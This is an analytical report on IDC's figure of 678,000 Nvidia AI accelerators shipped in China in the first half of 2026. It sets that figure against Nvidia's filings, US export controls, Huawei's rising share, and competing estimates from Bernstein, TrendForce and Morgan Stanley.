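# Nvidia's AI accelerator shipments to China in the first half of 2026

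## What was counted and who counted it

On 13 October 2026 Reuters reported figures on China's supply of AI chips from a report by International Data Corporation (IDC), a market-research company. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI accelerators shipped in China between January and June 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. That gave Nvidia 34% of the market and its Chinese rival Huawei 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), one of several retellings of the Reuters story.

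The figure of 678,000 units is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) said it had US licences to ship small amounts of the H200, a data-center chip, to specific Chinese customers, and that these shipments made up less than 1% of its Data Center revenue. That revenue was $89.0 billion, so the licensed sales were worth less than $0.9 billion. Spread over 678,000 units, that is at most about $1,300 each, a small fraction of the price of such a chip. In its outlook for the same quarter, Nvidia had assumed no revenue from sales of data-center processors and systems to China.

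The mismatch concerns only these licensed chips. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, for the half-year to 26 July, but that figure covers every product and is based on where the buyer has its headquarters. The open questions are which products IDC counted, how they reached China and where, if anywhere, they appear in Nvidia's books. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese account from the day of the Reuters story, says IDC did not specify which products the 34% covered, or whether they included the B200 and B300, newer chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

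### Chips, cards and servers

An AI accelerator is a chip, usually sold on a card or module, built to train or run AI models. This work mostly involves multiplying very large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of the small calculations at once. Nvidia's accelerators developed from video game hardware. Nvidia dates its invention of the graphics processing unit (GPU) to 1999, and in 2006 it introduced CUDA, software that opened the GPU to other kinds of computing. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on Nvidia GPUs, won the ImageNet image-recognition competition. Huawei, by contrast, designed its Ascend chips for AI alone. IDC therefore sorts accelerators into two classes, GPU and non-GPU.

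A chip is the packaged piece of silicon. A card or module is the circuit board that holds it, with its power supply and connectors, and a server is the complete computer. A typical server for training large models holds eight modules, so a reader who mistakes a count of servers for a count of accelerators will be off by a factor of eight. Most cards carry one chip, but a few carry several.

Press accounts of IDC's figures use these words loosely. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters story on IDC's count for the whole of 2025, gives the totals in "AI accelerator cards" and Huawei's part of the same total in "AI chips", and calls the whole market the "AI accelerator server market". The Chinese retellings of the October story count Nvidia's units in 颗, the measure word for chips, which may be only a journalist's choice. The choice of unit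 makes little difference for the H200, or for the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China before it, since each module carries one chip. It could matter more for a smaller product, but the list of products is missing.

A shipment is a unit that a market tracker such as IDC records as delivered in a given period. Unit share is a company's percentage of all units shipped. 劉 (2026) reports a total of 2.008 million accelerators for the first half of 2026 in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, an article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, or 34%.

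Such a count treats every unit equally, regardless of performance. By Nvidia's published specifications, an H20 performs about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, an H200 about 990 trillion and a B200 about 2,250 trillion. On that measure, one B200 is equivalent to about fifteen H20s. The gap is smaller for some jobs, such as generating an answer, where a model spends much of its time fetching data from memory. The H20 does this at about five-sixths of the H200's speed. Still, unit share is a poor guide to computing power unless one knows the mix of chips. If the average Nvidia unit were twice as fast as the average rival unit, a 34% unit share would be 51% of the computing power shipped. If it were half as fast, the same unit share would be 20%.

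Revenue also doesn't always follow unit shipments. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports IDC's worldwide figures for the second quarter of 2026. Shipments of servers with GPUs fell 10.8% from a year earlier, but revenue from them rose 28.1% because the average price went from about $118,600 to nearly $170,200. The report attributes most of the increase to memory prices and scarce components. The 44% fall in Nvidia's Chinese units is therefore not enough to work out the fall in their value.

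### From Nvidia to a buyer in China

Nvidia sells much of its output to companies that build or resell computers. It calls the companies that buy from it "direct customers". These include distributors, server makers and some cloud companies. "Indirect customers" buy Nvidia's products through a direct customer. A Chinese cloud company may be either.

Suppose Nvidia ships an H20 module in December 2024 to a server maker with headquarters in Taiwan. The server maker puts it and seven other modules into a machine, which it sends to a distributor in China in February 2025. The distributor sells the machine to a cloud company in Beijing, which switches it on in May.

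Nvidia records its revenue at the first of these steps. Under an older statement of its policy, *Revenue Recognition*, delivery occurs when the goods ship, provided that ownership and the risk of loss have passed to the customer. In this example, that means December, in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025. The entry doesn't change afterwards unless the customer returns the module. If Nvidia had sold to a distributor first, it would also have booked the sale then, less an allowance for returns. According to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in Nvidia's annual report for the year to 25 January 2026, certain distributors that hold stock may return specific products up to a percentage of the previous quarter's shipments.

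The country where Nvidia records a sale can also differ from the country where the chip goes. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer is headquartered, so the H20 in the example counts as a sale to Taiwan. In its *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its Data Center revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Conversely, if a company headquartered in China buys directly from Nvidia for a data center in another country, Nvidia records the sale under China even though no chip enters China.

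IDC would most likely count the module in February, when the finished server leaves the server maker. Accounts of the China report don't give its counting method, so the nearest guide is IDC's worldwide server tracker, a separate product. IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Grew 1.5% Year Over Year*, on the last quarter of 2020, defines revenue as the money server vendors book for initial shipments and upgrades, through direct and indirect channels, including the processors inside. IDC has a separate rule for when a unit counts. If the China report follows the same practice, the eight H20s enter the figures for the first half of 2025, weeks after Nvidia booked them and months before anyone in Beijing used them.

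If the Beijing company buys loose accelerator cards and installs them in an ordinary server itself, IDC's server tracker classes the machine as non-accelerated, as Stolarski and colleagues explain in their notes on definitions. A count based on servers would miss those cards, but one based on chip makers' deliveries would include them. It is unclear which kind of count the 678,000 figure more closely resembles.

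A shipment tracker and a set of accounts can disagree about the same chip without either being wrong. With a delay of a few weeks or months between sale and shipment, some units that Nvidia sold in 2025 could have shipped in the first half of 2026. Whether there was enough stock for this depends largely on each chip's legal status.

### Two permissions

A sale of an advanced Nvidia chip to China may need approval from both the US and Chinese governments. A US export licence permits a company to send a controlled chip to a named destination or buyer. Chinese companies must also obtain import approval from Beijing, even for Nvidia chips that comply with US export rules, according to 劉, who presents the requirement as part of a wider push for domestic chips.

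Nvidia needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments to sell these chips in China, and getting one does not guarantee the other. In February 2026 the US government licensed small shipments of the H200 to specific customers in China. Nvidia wrote around then that it had earned nothing under the licence and did not yet know whether China would let any of the chips in. By August some had gone through, but Nvidia reported that the Chinese government had restricted the sales and that it could not sell everything it had licences for. A licence therefore limits how many chips Nvidia can legally sell, but it is weak evidence that any were sold.

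Under US rules, a chip below set performance thresholds may go to China without a licence unless the government adds a specific requirement. Other Nvidia chips reach China without the licence they need, a trade called unofficial supply here. A market tracker that works from server shipments has no obvious way to tell these chips from the licence-free ones, since the servers look the same either way.

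### The controls and the chips cut down for China

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company had "about 95% market share" in China before the export controls, as quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the quoted passage he gave no year and did not say whether he meant units or revenue, and he was arguing that Nvidia should be free to compete abroad. It is reasonable to infer from his claim that Nvidia dominated the market, but not to subtract IDC's 34% from his figure, because the two do not come from the same series.

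The United States first restricted Nvidia's newest and strongest accelerators in August 2022, when it told the company that it would need a licence to send China the A100 and the H100. In October the Commerce Department issued general rules with two limits, one on a chip's computing performance and one, set at 600 gigabytes a second, on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of accelerators that must constantly swap results. Because the rules covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could comply by slowing the links alone. It cut the A100's from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. For AI work the two chips kept essentially all of the arithmetic speed of the originals.

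The Commerce Department closed that route in October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed and relied on a score called total processing performance, which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Data-center chips that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and a second test, of performance relative to silicon area, covered many chips below that score. The A800 scored about 5,000 and the H800 about 15,800, so the new rules stopped both.

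Nvidia responded with the H20, which it designed to comply with the rules then in force, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). This time the company reduced the chip's computing speed. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368 (296 times 8), just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have needed a licence. Nvidia kept the links at the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 had. The H20 was therefore weak for training models but rather good for running them.

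Nvidia sold the H20, its main product for China, without an export licence through 2024 and into 2025. In April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 needed one too. IDC measured its 44% decline against the first half of 2025, so Nvidia could still ship the H20 without a licence for more than three months of the comparison period.

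## IDC's shipment data and the size of the decline

IDC's report covers Nvidia and eleven Chinese suppliers of data-center AI accelerators. Huawei shipped 572,000 units in the first half of 2026. T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design arm, came third with 133,000. Cambricon, Kunlunxin (Baidu's chip business), Hygon and Moore Threads followed, each with between 50,000 and 100,000. The figures for T-Head and these four come from 东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), a reprint of a Southern Metropolis Daily article by a reporter who saw IDC's data.

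| Supplier | Units, January to June 2026 | Unit share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 50,000–100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 50,000–100,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | 50,000–100,000 | 3% |
| Moore Threads | 50,000–100,000 | not reported |
| Whole market | 2,008,000 | 100% |

The five other Chinese suppliers and foreign ones such as the American company AMD share the remaining market, about a sixth of the total. TechNode reports that nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers increased their shipments from a year earlier. Press accounts don't name the other two.

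### Checking the total

IDC splits the market into 1.016 million non-GPU accelerators, nearly 80% more than a year earlier, and 991,000 GPUs, 26% fewer. Non-GPU chips outnumbered GPUs for the first time. The two classes add up to 2.007 million, a thousand short of the total, presumably because of rounding. 劉 and Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) both give these numbers. 虎嗅网's *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026), an article on the chip businesses of China's big technology companies, gives the same total and non-GPU count.

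These accounts all come from the same IDC report, most of them through the same Reuters story, so their agreement rules out little more than copying errors. The Southern Metropolis Daily article is a somewhat better check because its reporter had seen IDC data and gave the same figures for Nvidia and Huawei as Reuters did.

The total of 2.008 million units is also consistent with the rounded market shares. If 678,000 units are 34% of the market, to the nearest percent, the market is between 1.965 and 2.024 million units. If Huawei's 572,000 units are 28%, it is between 2.007 and 2.080 million. Only totals from 2.007 to 2.024 million fit both shares, and 2.008 million is just within that range.

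IDC credits Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon with 95% of non-GPU accelerators, or about 965,000 units. But the individual figures for the four companies add up to only 865,000 to 896,000, or 85% to 88% of that class, even allowing for rounding. The 95% may be based on a narrower definition of the class or on revenue, although 虎嗅网 describes it as a share of shipments. The gap is 3% to 5% of the whole market. It doesn't affect Nvidia's own count, but it is a reason to treat the split between classes with caution.

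### How many fewer chips

If the 678,000 units shipped were 44% fewer than in the first half of 2025, Nvidia shipped about 1.21 million accelerators in China in that earlier period (678,000 divided by 0.56). The decline was therefore roughly 530,000 units. Rounding has little effect on this estimate, since a fall of between 43.5% and 44.5% would put the 2025 figure between 1.20 million and 1.22 million.

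Working out when the decline happened requires a figure for the second half of 2025, which can only be derived from IDC's full-year count. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (Pan and Chen, 2026), the April Reuters story on that count, put Nvidia at around 2.2 million cards, or 55% of a market of approximately 4 million. Reuters later corrected the story to clarify an attribution, but the numbers are the same as in the Khaleej Times copy. Subtracting the 1.21 million cards shipped in the first half of 2025 leaves about 0.99 million for the second half. Shipments therefore fell 31% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

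Rounding does matter here. "Around 2.2 million" for 2025 could mean anything from 2.15 to 2.25 million. The second-half figure is that total minus the first half, so it has all of the total's uncertainty plus a smaller amount from the first half. It falls between 0.93 and 1.05 million, which puts the decline into the first half of 2026 between 27% and 36%, so the data allow nothing more precise than "roughly 30%".

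A third baseline is half of Nvidia's 2025 total, or about 1.1 million units, which doesn't depend on how shipments were divided between the two halves. The 678,000 units shipped in the first half of 2026 are 38% below it. That 38% is probably the best single figure for how far Nvidia's pace in 2026 is below its pace in 2025. The 44% decline is larger because it is measured against the stronger half of 2025.

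On IDC's numbers, Nvidia's shipments fell by only about 18% from the first half of 2025 to the second, and the larger drop came in 2026. This timing is a little odd, because one would expect the H20 licence requirement of April 2025 to cause a collapse in the second half of that year. Chips delivered before or just after the April decision may have taken months to pass through server makers, or IDC may have counted products other than the H20.

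All this assumes that the two IDC reports measure the same thing. Reuters described the market as AI accelerator servers in April and, according to secondhand accounts, as data-center AI accelerators in October. The difference may be only in wording. But if the annual count included 100,000 Nvidia cards that the later count excluded, the fall from the second half of 2025 would be 24% instead of 31%. If it instead omitted 100,000 cards that the later count included, the fall would be 38%. The year-on-year decline of 44% is more reliable, because IDC calculated it and presumably applied one definition to both periods.

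### Lower volume and a lower share

Nvidia's share was 34% in early 2026 and 55% for the whole of 2025, but the proper comparison is with the first half of 2025. The retellings of the October story don't give a market total for that period, so it must be calculated from the growth rates. GPU shipments fell 26% to 991,000, which implies about 1.34 million a year earlier. Shipments of non-GPU accelerators rose nearly 80% to 1.016 million, which implies a little over 0.56 million a year earlier. The total for the first half of 2025 was therefore about 1.90 million units, or 1.92 million if "nearly 80%" means as little as 75%, and the market grew by only about 5% over the year.

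Nvidia's 1.21 million units were about 64% of that earlier market, so its share fell by some 30 percentage points. Nvidia shipped fewer units while other suppliers' combined shipments almost doubled, from about 0.69 million to 1.33 million.

The decline in Nvidia's shipments and the growth of other suppliers each explain about half of the fall in its share from 64% to 34%. If the others had stayed at 0.69 million units while Nvidia fell to 678,000, its share would have dropped to about 50%, a loss of 14 points. The others' growth would then account for the remaining 16. Reversing the order of the calculation gives a similar split. If Nvidia had kept shipping 1.21 million units while the others grew as they did, its share would have dropped to about 48%, a loss of 16 points, and its own decline would account for the remaining 14. Nvidia would therefore have lost its majority of the market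 even if export rules had not reduced its shipments, provided that its rivals had still found buyers for as many chips.

That proviso matters a lot, since some Chinese companies bought domestic accelerators because they couldn't get enough from Nvidia. 虎嗅网 attributes the rise in Chinese shipments both to new demand and to orders that replaced restricted Nvidia products. If Nvidia had shipped more, its rivals might have shipped fewer, so the split into halves is only an accounting breakdown and doesn't estimate the effect of the export controls.

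The same article describes a shortage of Chinese chips, with demand more than ten times supply and delivery dates over a year away. In such a market, shipment counts mostly measure how many accelerators each supplier could make and deliver, so they are a poor guide to which ones buyers would have preferred.

GPU shipments fell by 26% entirely because Nvidia, which makes up most of that class, shipped fewer. Other suppliers' GPU shipments more than doubled, from about 130,000 in the first half of 2025 to 313,000 a year later. IDC's split between the two classes of chip is therefore not evidence that Chinese buyers are giving up GPUs.

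### Huawei over the same eighteen months

Huawei's figure for the first half of 2025 is less precise than Nvidia's. Radar Digital reports "just over 300,000" and TechNode "more than 300,000". The Chinese accounts write 30多万 ("300,000-odd"), which could mean anything up to 400,000. Huawei's growth to 572,000 was therefore between 43% and 91%, with the upper end more likely if Radar Digital's wording is right.

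Pan and Chen put Huawei's 2025 shipments at around 812,000 units. Subtracting the first half leaves about 410,000 to 510,000 for the second, so Huawei's shipments grew between 12% and 39% from that half to the first half of 2026. The table compares these results with Nvidia's. The last column contains IDC's own figures, and the first two are calculated from rounded numbers.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
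|---|---|---|---|
| Whole market | about 1.90 million | about 2.1 million | 2.008 million |
| Nvidia, units | about 1.21 million | about 0.99 million | 678,000 |
| Nvidia, share | about 64% | about 47% | 34% |
| Huawei, units | 300,000–400,000 | 410,000–510,000 | 572,000 |
| Huawei, share | 16–21% | 20–24% | 28% |

Nvidia shipped 106,000 more units than Huawei in early 2026, down from a lead of at least 800,000 a year before. The lead shrank mainly because Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 units, while Huawei's rose by between 170,000 and 270,000.

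Suppliers other than Nvidia shipped about 640,000 more units in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and Huawei accounted for between a quarter and slightly over two-fifths of that increase. Other makers of non-GPU chips added between 180,000 and 280,000 units, and GPU makers other than Nvidia added about 185,000. The smaller companies seem to have grown quickly. Cambricon and Kunlunxin each shipped about 116,000 cards in 2025, an average of 58,000 per half, and their market shares imply that they shipped at least 90,000 and 70,000 respectively in the first half of 2026. T-Head shipped 133,000 cards in the same period, about the same as its half-year average in 2025, when it shipped 265,000 in total.

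### IDC's forecast for 2026

IDC expects shipments in China to grow by 19% in 2026 and GPU shipments to fall by 9%, according to 劉. Both forecasts imply a much stronger second half. Growth of 19% from about 4 million units would bring the year's total to nearly 4.8 million. Since 2.0 million have already shipped, about 2.75 million would have to ship between July and December, 37% more than in the first six months.

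The forecast for GPUs is more surprising. Shipments fell 26% in the first half, so they would have to recover in the second for the full-year decline to be only 9%. The published figures don't include total GPU shipments for 2025, but Nvidia and AMD alone shipped about 2.36 million. Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon and Kunlunxin, all in the non-GPU class, shipped 1.31 million, which leaves at most 2.7 million for GPUs. If shipments fall 9% from a total in that range, then after subtracting the 991,000 shipped in the first half, roughly 1.2 to 1.5 million GPUs would ship in the second half of 2026, more than in the same months of 2025.

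Press accounts of the forecast don't identify who would ship the units. If Nvidia's shipments stayed at 678,000, the other GPU makers would need to increase theirs from 313,000 in the first half to at least 480,000 in the second. That is a steep rise in six months for companies that already struggle to get enough manufacturing capacity, though their shipments more than doubled in the previous year. Alternatively, IDC may expect Nvidia's shipments to rise.

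### How IDC counts

IDC describes its research method as "proprietary tracking" in its *2025H1 China Public Cloud Services Market Tracker* (2025), which covers a different market. For hardware, IDC generally bases its estimates on several partial records: vendor interviews, distributor data, import records, component supplier information and company accounts. Analysts then reconcile the local numbers with regional and worldwide totals.

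Each kind of record would cover a different set of Nvidia chips. A server maker in China knows how many accelerators it installed, whatever their origin, but may not want to discuss all of them. Import records include only chips declared at customs. Component suppliers can tell IDC how many modules left the factory, but not where they ended up. It is unknown how IDC weighed such sources to reach the 678,000 figure. The weighting could change the number considerably, since Nvidia has no factory in China whose output could be counted.

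Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, made a similar point in September 2026, 东方财富网 reports. He told journalists that Nvidia's share in China was hard to calculate, but that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably already overtaken Nvidia in the data Huawei could count. Huawei has an interest in saying so, but his ranking and IDC's could both come from honest counts if IDC included Nvidia units that Huawei could not see.

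The classes are clearer, at least if the China report follows IDC's worldwide server tracker. Stolarski and colleagues define a GPU in a server as typically a programmable graphics card that may also do general computing. Their other class, "other accelerated", includes chips that customers can configure after manufacture and single-purpose chips that nobody can reconfigure. Huawei's Ascend is the second kind. These definitions are based on a chip's design, not its speed or legal status.

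IDC has not said publicly whether it has revised its figures for early 2025, as market trackers often do when late information comes in. A revision would not affect the 44% figure, because IDC would presumably compare 2026 with its latest figure for 2025. But it would make the estimate for the second half of 2025 unreliable, because that estimate combines an annual total from around April 2026 with a year-on-year comparison from October.

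### What IDC has not published

The full report is not public, and the press accounts, which cover only parts of it, give no revenue for Nvidia's accelerators in China. IDC's server tracker valued the Chinese server market at $26.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 43% from a year earlier. That figure can't be used to calculate a price for Nvidia's units because it covers all servers from all vendors, including servers without accelerators.

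凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports that the data doesn't list the products counted in Nvidia's 34%, which is its most serious omission. IDC may have left out the B200 and B300 because Nvidia can't legally sell them in China, or it may have counted whatever chips its sources reported in Chinese servers.

If even a modest share of the 2026 chips were faster models, the total computing power shipped could have risen while the number of units fell. Suppose, as an illustration, that all 1.21 million Nvidia units in the first half of 2025 were H20s, and that a year later 90% were H20s and 10% were B200s. At Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, the B200s would supply more than 60% of the computing power in the 2026 shipments. The total computing power shipped would have risen by about a third, while the number of units fell by 44%.

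## Other estimates of Nvidia's share in China

Most other estimates put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2026 far below IDC's 34%, and one puts it at zero. Forecasts for all foreign suppliers together range from about 10% to, on one reading, 55%. Few of these figures come with a stated method, and several were published well before the end of the year they cover.

### Bernstein's 40% and 8%

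ABC News reported in June 2026 that Bernstein, a brokerage and research firm, estimated Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at about 40% in 2025, roughly level with Huawei's. For 2026, Bernstein forecast shares of around 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei.

IDC's unit count for 2025 gives Nvidia a 55% share and Huawei 20%. Bernstein's estimate of Nvidia's 2025 share was at first similar, at 54%, down from 66% in 2024, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025), published on 5 December 2025. By January 2026 Bernstein had cut that estimate by 14 points to 40%, level with Huawei, according to Li's *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*, in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES. Such a large cut for a year that was almost over suggests that Bernstein had little firm data on deliveries. Bernstein kept its forecast of 8% for 2026,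 which ranked Nvidia below AMD, at 12%. That forecast predates the H200 licences of February 2026 and presumably depended more on what the US and Chinese governments would allow than on the trend in Nvidia's shipments.

Bernstein probably measures sales in money, since Aigazine's *China AI Chip Market* gives Bernstein's forecasts in dollars, with a market of $37 billion in 2025. That doesn't easily explain why Bernstein puts Nvidia's share at 40% when IDC, which counts units, puts it at 55%. For both to be right, the average Nvidia unit must have cost a little over half as much as the average rival unit. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, puts Huawei's AI chip revenue for 2025 at $7.5 billion, or about $9,200 for each of the 812,000 units IDC counted. Reuters reported in early 2024 that Nvidia was charging Chinese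 distributors $12,000 to $15,000 for an H20. At those prices, measuring in money should raise Nvidia's share. Bernstein more likely counted fewer Nvidia chips than IDC, more Huawei chips, or both.

Bernstein's 8% forecast is even harder to reconcile with IDC's count. IDC expects a market of nearly 4.8 million accelerators in 2026. Even if Nvidia shipped nothing after June, its 678,000 units would be 14% of that. The market would have to be about 8.5 million for them to be 8%. A forecast that counted only legal sales could be that low, but it is unclear from press accounts whether Bernstein's did.

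Bernstein writes for investors, and a forecast that Chinese chips will quickly replace Nvidia's gives them a reason to buy shares in Chinese chipmakers. But Bernstein also has a reputation for accuracy to protect, so its interest is less direct than a chip company's.

### TrendForce and Morgan Stanley on foreign suppliers

The mid-2026 figures in the South China Morning Post come from TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei. TrendForce expected foreign suppliers to have 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34% in 2025 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). It expected Chinese chip suppliers to have 56%, and chips that Chinese internet companies design themselves to have 23%.

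For 2025, IDC put the combined share of Nvidia and AMD at 59%, 25 points above TrendForce's figure for all foreign suppliers. Some of the difference may come from the internet companies' own chips, which TrendForce put at 20% of the market. T-Head and Kunlunxin, the chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu, made up less than 10% of IDC's count. TrendForce may include chips that companies make for their own data centers and that IDC misses. But adding enough of these chips to IDC's total to raise the internet companies' share to 20% would lower the foreign share only to about 52%.

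Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports TrendForce's August forecast that Chinese accelerators would take 90% of the market. That leaves 10% for foreign suppliers, half the share TrendForce had expected in June. The August forecast may cover only high-end processors, since TrendForce refers to the "high-end AI server market" and expects Chinese shipments of such chips to grow by more than 83%.

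The June forecast could be compatible with IDC's count. Of 4.8 million accelerators, 21% is about 1 million. Subtracting Nvidia's first-half shipments leaves about 330,000 for Nvidia's second half and other foreign suppliers' full year. If the August forecast covers the same market, it is incompatible with IDC's count, because 10% is 480,000 units, fewer than IDC counted for Nvidia in the first half.

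The same article credits its table of 2025 shipments to TrendForce. The table's figures of 2.2 million units for Nvidia and 812,000 for Huawei are the same ones Reuters attributed to IDC in April, so it would be a mistake to treat the table as an independent count.

DIGITIMES reported in July that Chinese chips had passed half of the market (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). The article's public summary doesn't name the firm that produced the figure. A share above half is consistent with IDC's count and with the forecasts from TrendForce and Bernstein, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

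In a research note of 8 October 2026, Morgan Stanley put China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 35% in 2025, 45% in 2026 and 68% in 2027, 东方财富网 reports. The 2026 estimate seems to leave 55% for foreign suppliers, well above any figure in IDC's count for that year.

That subtraction works only if China gets all the chips it needs. Suppose Chinese companies need 6 million accelerators, and domestic suppliers deliver 2.7 million and foreign suppliers 1.5 million. Self-sufficiency is then 45%, but foreign suppliers have 36% of shipments, and companies are 1.8 million accelerators short. Buyers report that Chinese chips are scarce, so a gap of this kind is likely. It would also explain why Morgan Stanley's figure for the year is 45%, even though five Chinese suppliers alone had 47% of the units in IDC's data for the first half. Like Bernstein, Morgan Stanley serves investors, and its note presents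 2027 as the turning point for domestic chips.

### What Huang and Xu said

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the lowest estimate on a podcast of 30 April 2026, saying, "Today, in China, we have now dropped to zero" (quoted in Ranasinghe, *Nvidia Has Zero Market Share In China After Export Controls*, 2026). In May he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026).

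Huang cited no count, and he was probably talking about Nvidia's own current sales. By that measure, he may have been nearly right. Tom's Hardware writes that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of the year. Nvidia's filing for the quarter to 26 July records some licensed H200s, so this is literally true only if all of them shipped in July. But Nvidia's chips can still reach Chinese data centers by other routes or from older stock, even when its own legal sales are close to zero. *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Reuters review that found Chinese projects worth more than $3 billion built around restricted Nvidia chips, though that sum includes plans, buildings and power systems.

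Huang had a clear reason to choose the lowest number. He was arguing that export controls had handed Huawei a large market, and a share of zero supports that argument better than a share of one third would.

Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu) said on 17 September that Ascend "should" (应该) have overtaken Nvidia in the data Huawei could count, according to the Chinese transcript. Huawei's English release, as carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), omits "should" and reads "Ascend has surpassed NVIDIA". 虎嗅网 notes that he gave no share or counting method, and he also gave no period. Nvidia led by only 106,000 units in IDC's count for the first half, and Huawei was growing while Nvidia shrank, so Huawei could have been ahead by September even if that count is right.

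The agreement between Huang and Huawei is only weak evidence that Nvidia's share was low, because a low figure suited them both. Huang wanted looser export controls, and Huawei was selling competing chips.

| Who | When | Period | Share | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | December 2025 | 2025 and 2026 | Nvidia 54%, then 8% | Estimate and forecast, probably by value |
| Bernstein | June 2026 (press report) | 2025 and 2026 | Nvidia 40%, then 8% | Estimate and forecast, probably by value |
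| Huang | April 2026 | Current at the time | Nvidia zero | Statement, probably about legal sales |
| TrendForce | June 2026 | 2026 | All foreign suppliers 21% | Forecast, measure unclear |
| TrendForce | August 2026 | 2026 | All foreign suppliers 10% | Forecast, perhaps high-end chips only |
| Xu | September 2026 | Not given | Nvidia below Huawei | Statement from Huawei's own data |
| Morgan Stanley | October 2026 | 2026 | Chinese suppliers 45% of need | Forecast of self-sufficiency |
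| IDC | October 2026 | January to June 2026 | Nvidia 34% | Count of units |

Estimates of Nvidia's share depend on the length of the period covered, even within one firm's data. IDC put Nvidia's share at about 64% in the first half of 2025 and 47% in the second. If Nvidia shipped another 678,000 units in the second half of 2026 and the market grew as IDC expects, its share for the year would be about 28%, even though its shipments had not fallen further.

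Purchases and shipments can also fall in different years, so a survey of spending and a shipment tracker may date the same chip differently.

### Ranking by units, value and computing power

Nvidia led Huawei in units in the first half of 2026, 678,000 to 572,000. Comparing their computing power requires knowing each chip's speed, and Huawei's main products in the period were probably the Ascend 910B and 910C. Xu said in September that supply of the newer 950PR was "not very big" and that large machines based on the 950DT were still in testing.

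Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia's Void in China* (2025) reports that the Atlas 900, a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, performs 300 petaflops, or 300,000 trillion operations a second. That is about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second per chip. The 910C combines two pieces of silicon of the kind in the older 910B, which implies roughly 390 trillion for the 910B. On the same measure, Nvidia's H20 performs 148 trillion and its B200 about 2,250 trillion. DoNews' *95%到8%* (2026), citing a Chinese trade newspaper, puts the H20 at 15% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which matches the two chips' published 16-bit speeds.

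Multiplying units by speed gives Huawei about 447 exaflops if every unit was a 910C and 223 if every unit was a 910B. An exaflop is a thousand petaflops. The table compares these totals with three hypothetical mixes of Nvidia chips.

| Nvidia's 678,000 units | Nvidia's total | If Huawei shipped only 910Cs (447) | If Huawei shipped only 910Bs (223) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H20 | 100 exaflops | Huawei leads, 4.5 times | Huawei leads, 2.2 times |
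| 90% H20, 10% B200 | 243 exaflops | Huawei leads, 1.8 times | Nvidia leads, 1.1 times |
| 70% H20, 30% B200 | 528 exaflops | Nvidia leads, 1.2 times | Nvidia leads, 2.4 times |

Nvidia would draw level in computing power if B200s made up between 9% and 24% of its units, or roughly 58,000 to 165,000 chips, and the rest were H20s. The ranking on that measure could therefore depend on how many B200s arrived through unofficial supply and whether IDC counted them.

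Huawei's mix is almost as uncertain as Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, treated an output of 800,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates. IDC counted 812,000 shipped. Either Huawei made far more than outsiders thought, or it sold from stock, or IDC's count includes smaller and slower Ascend cards. If it includes many of those cards, Huawei's total could be below even the lower figure in the example.

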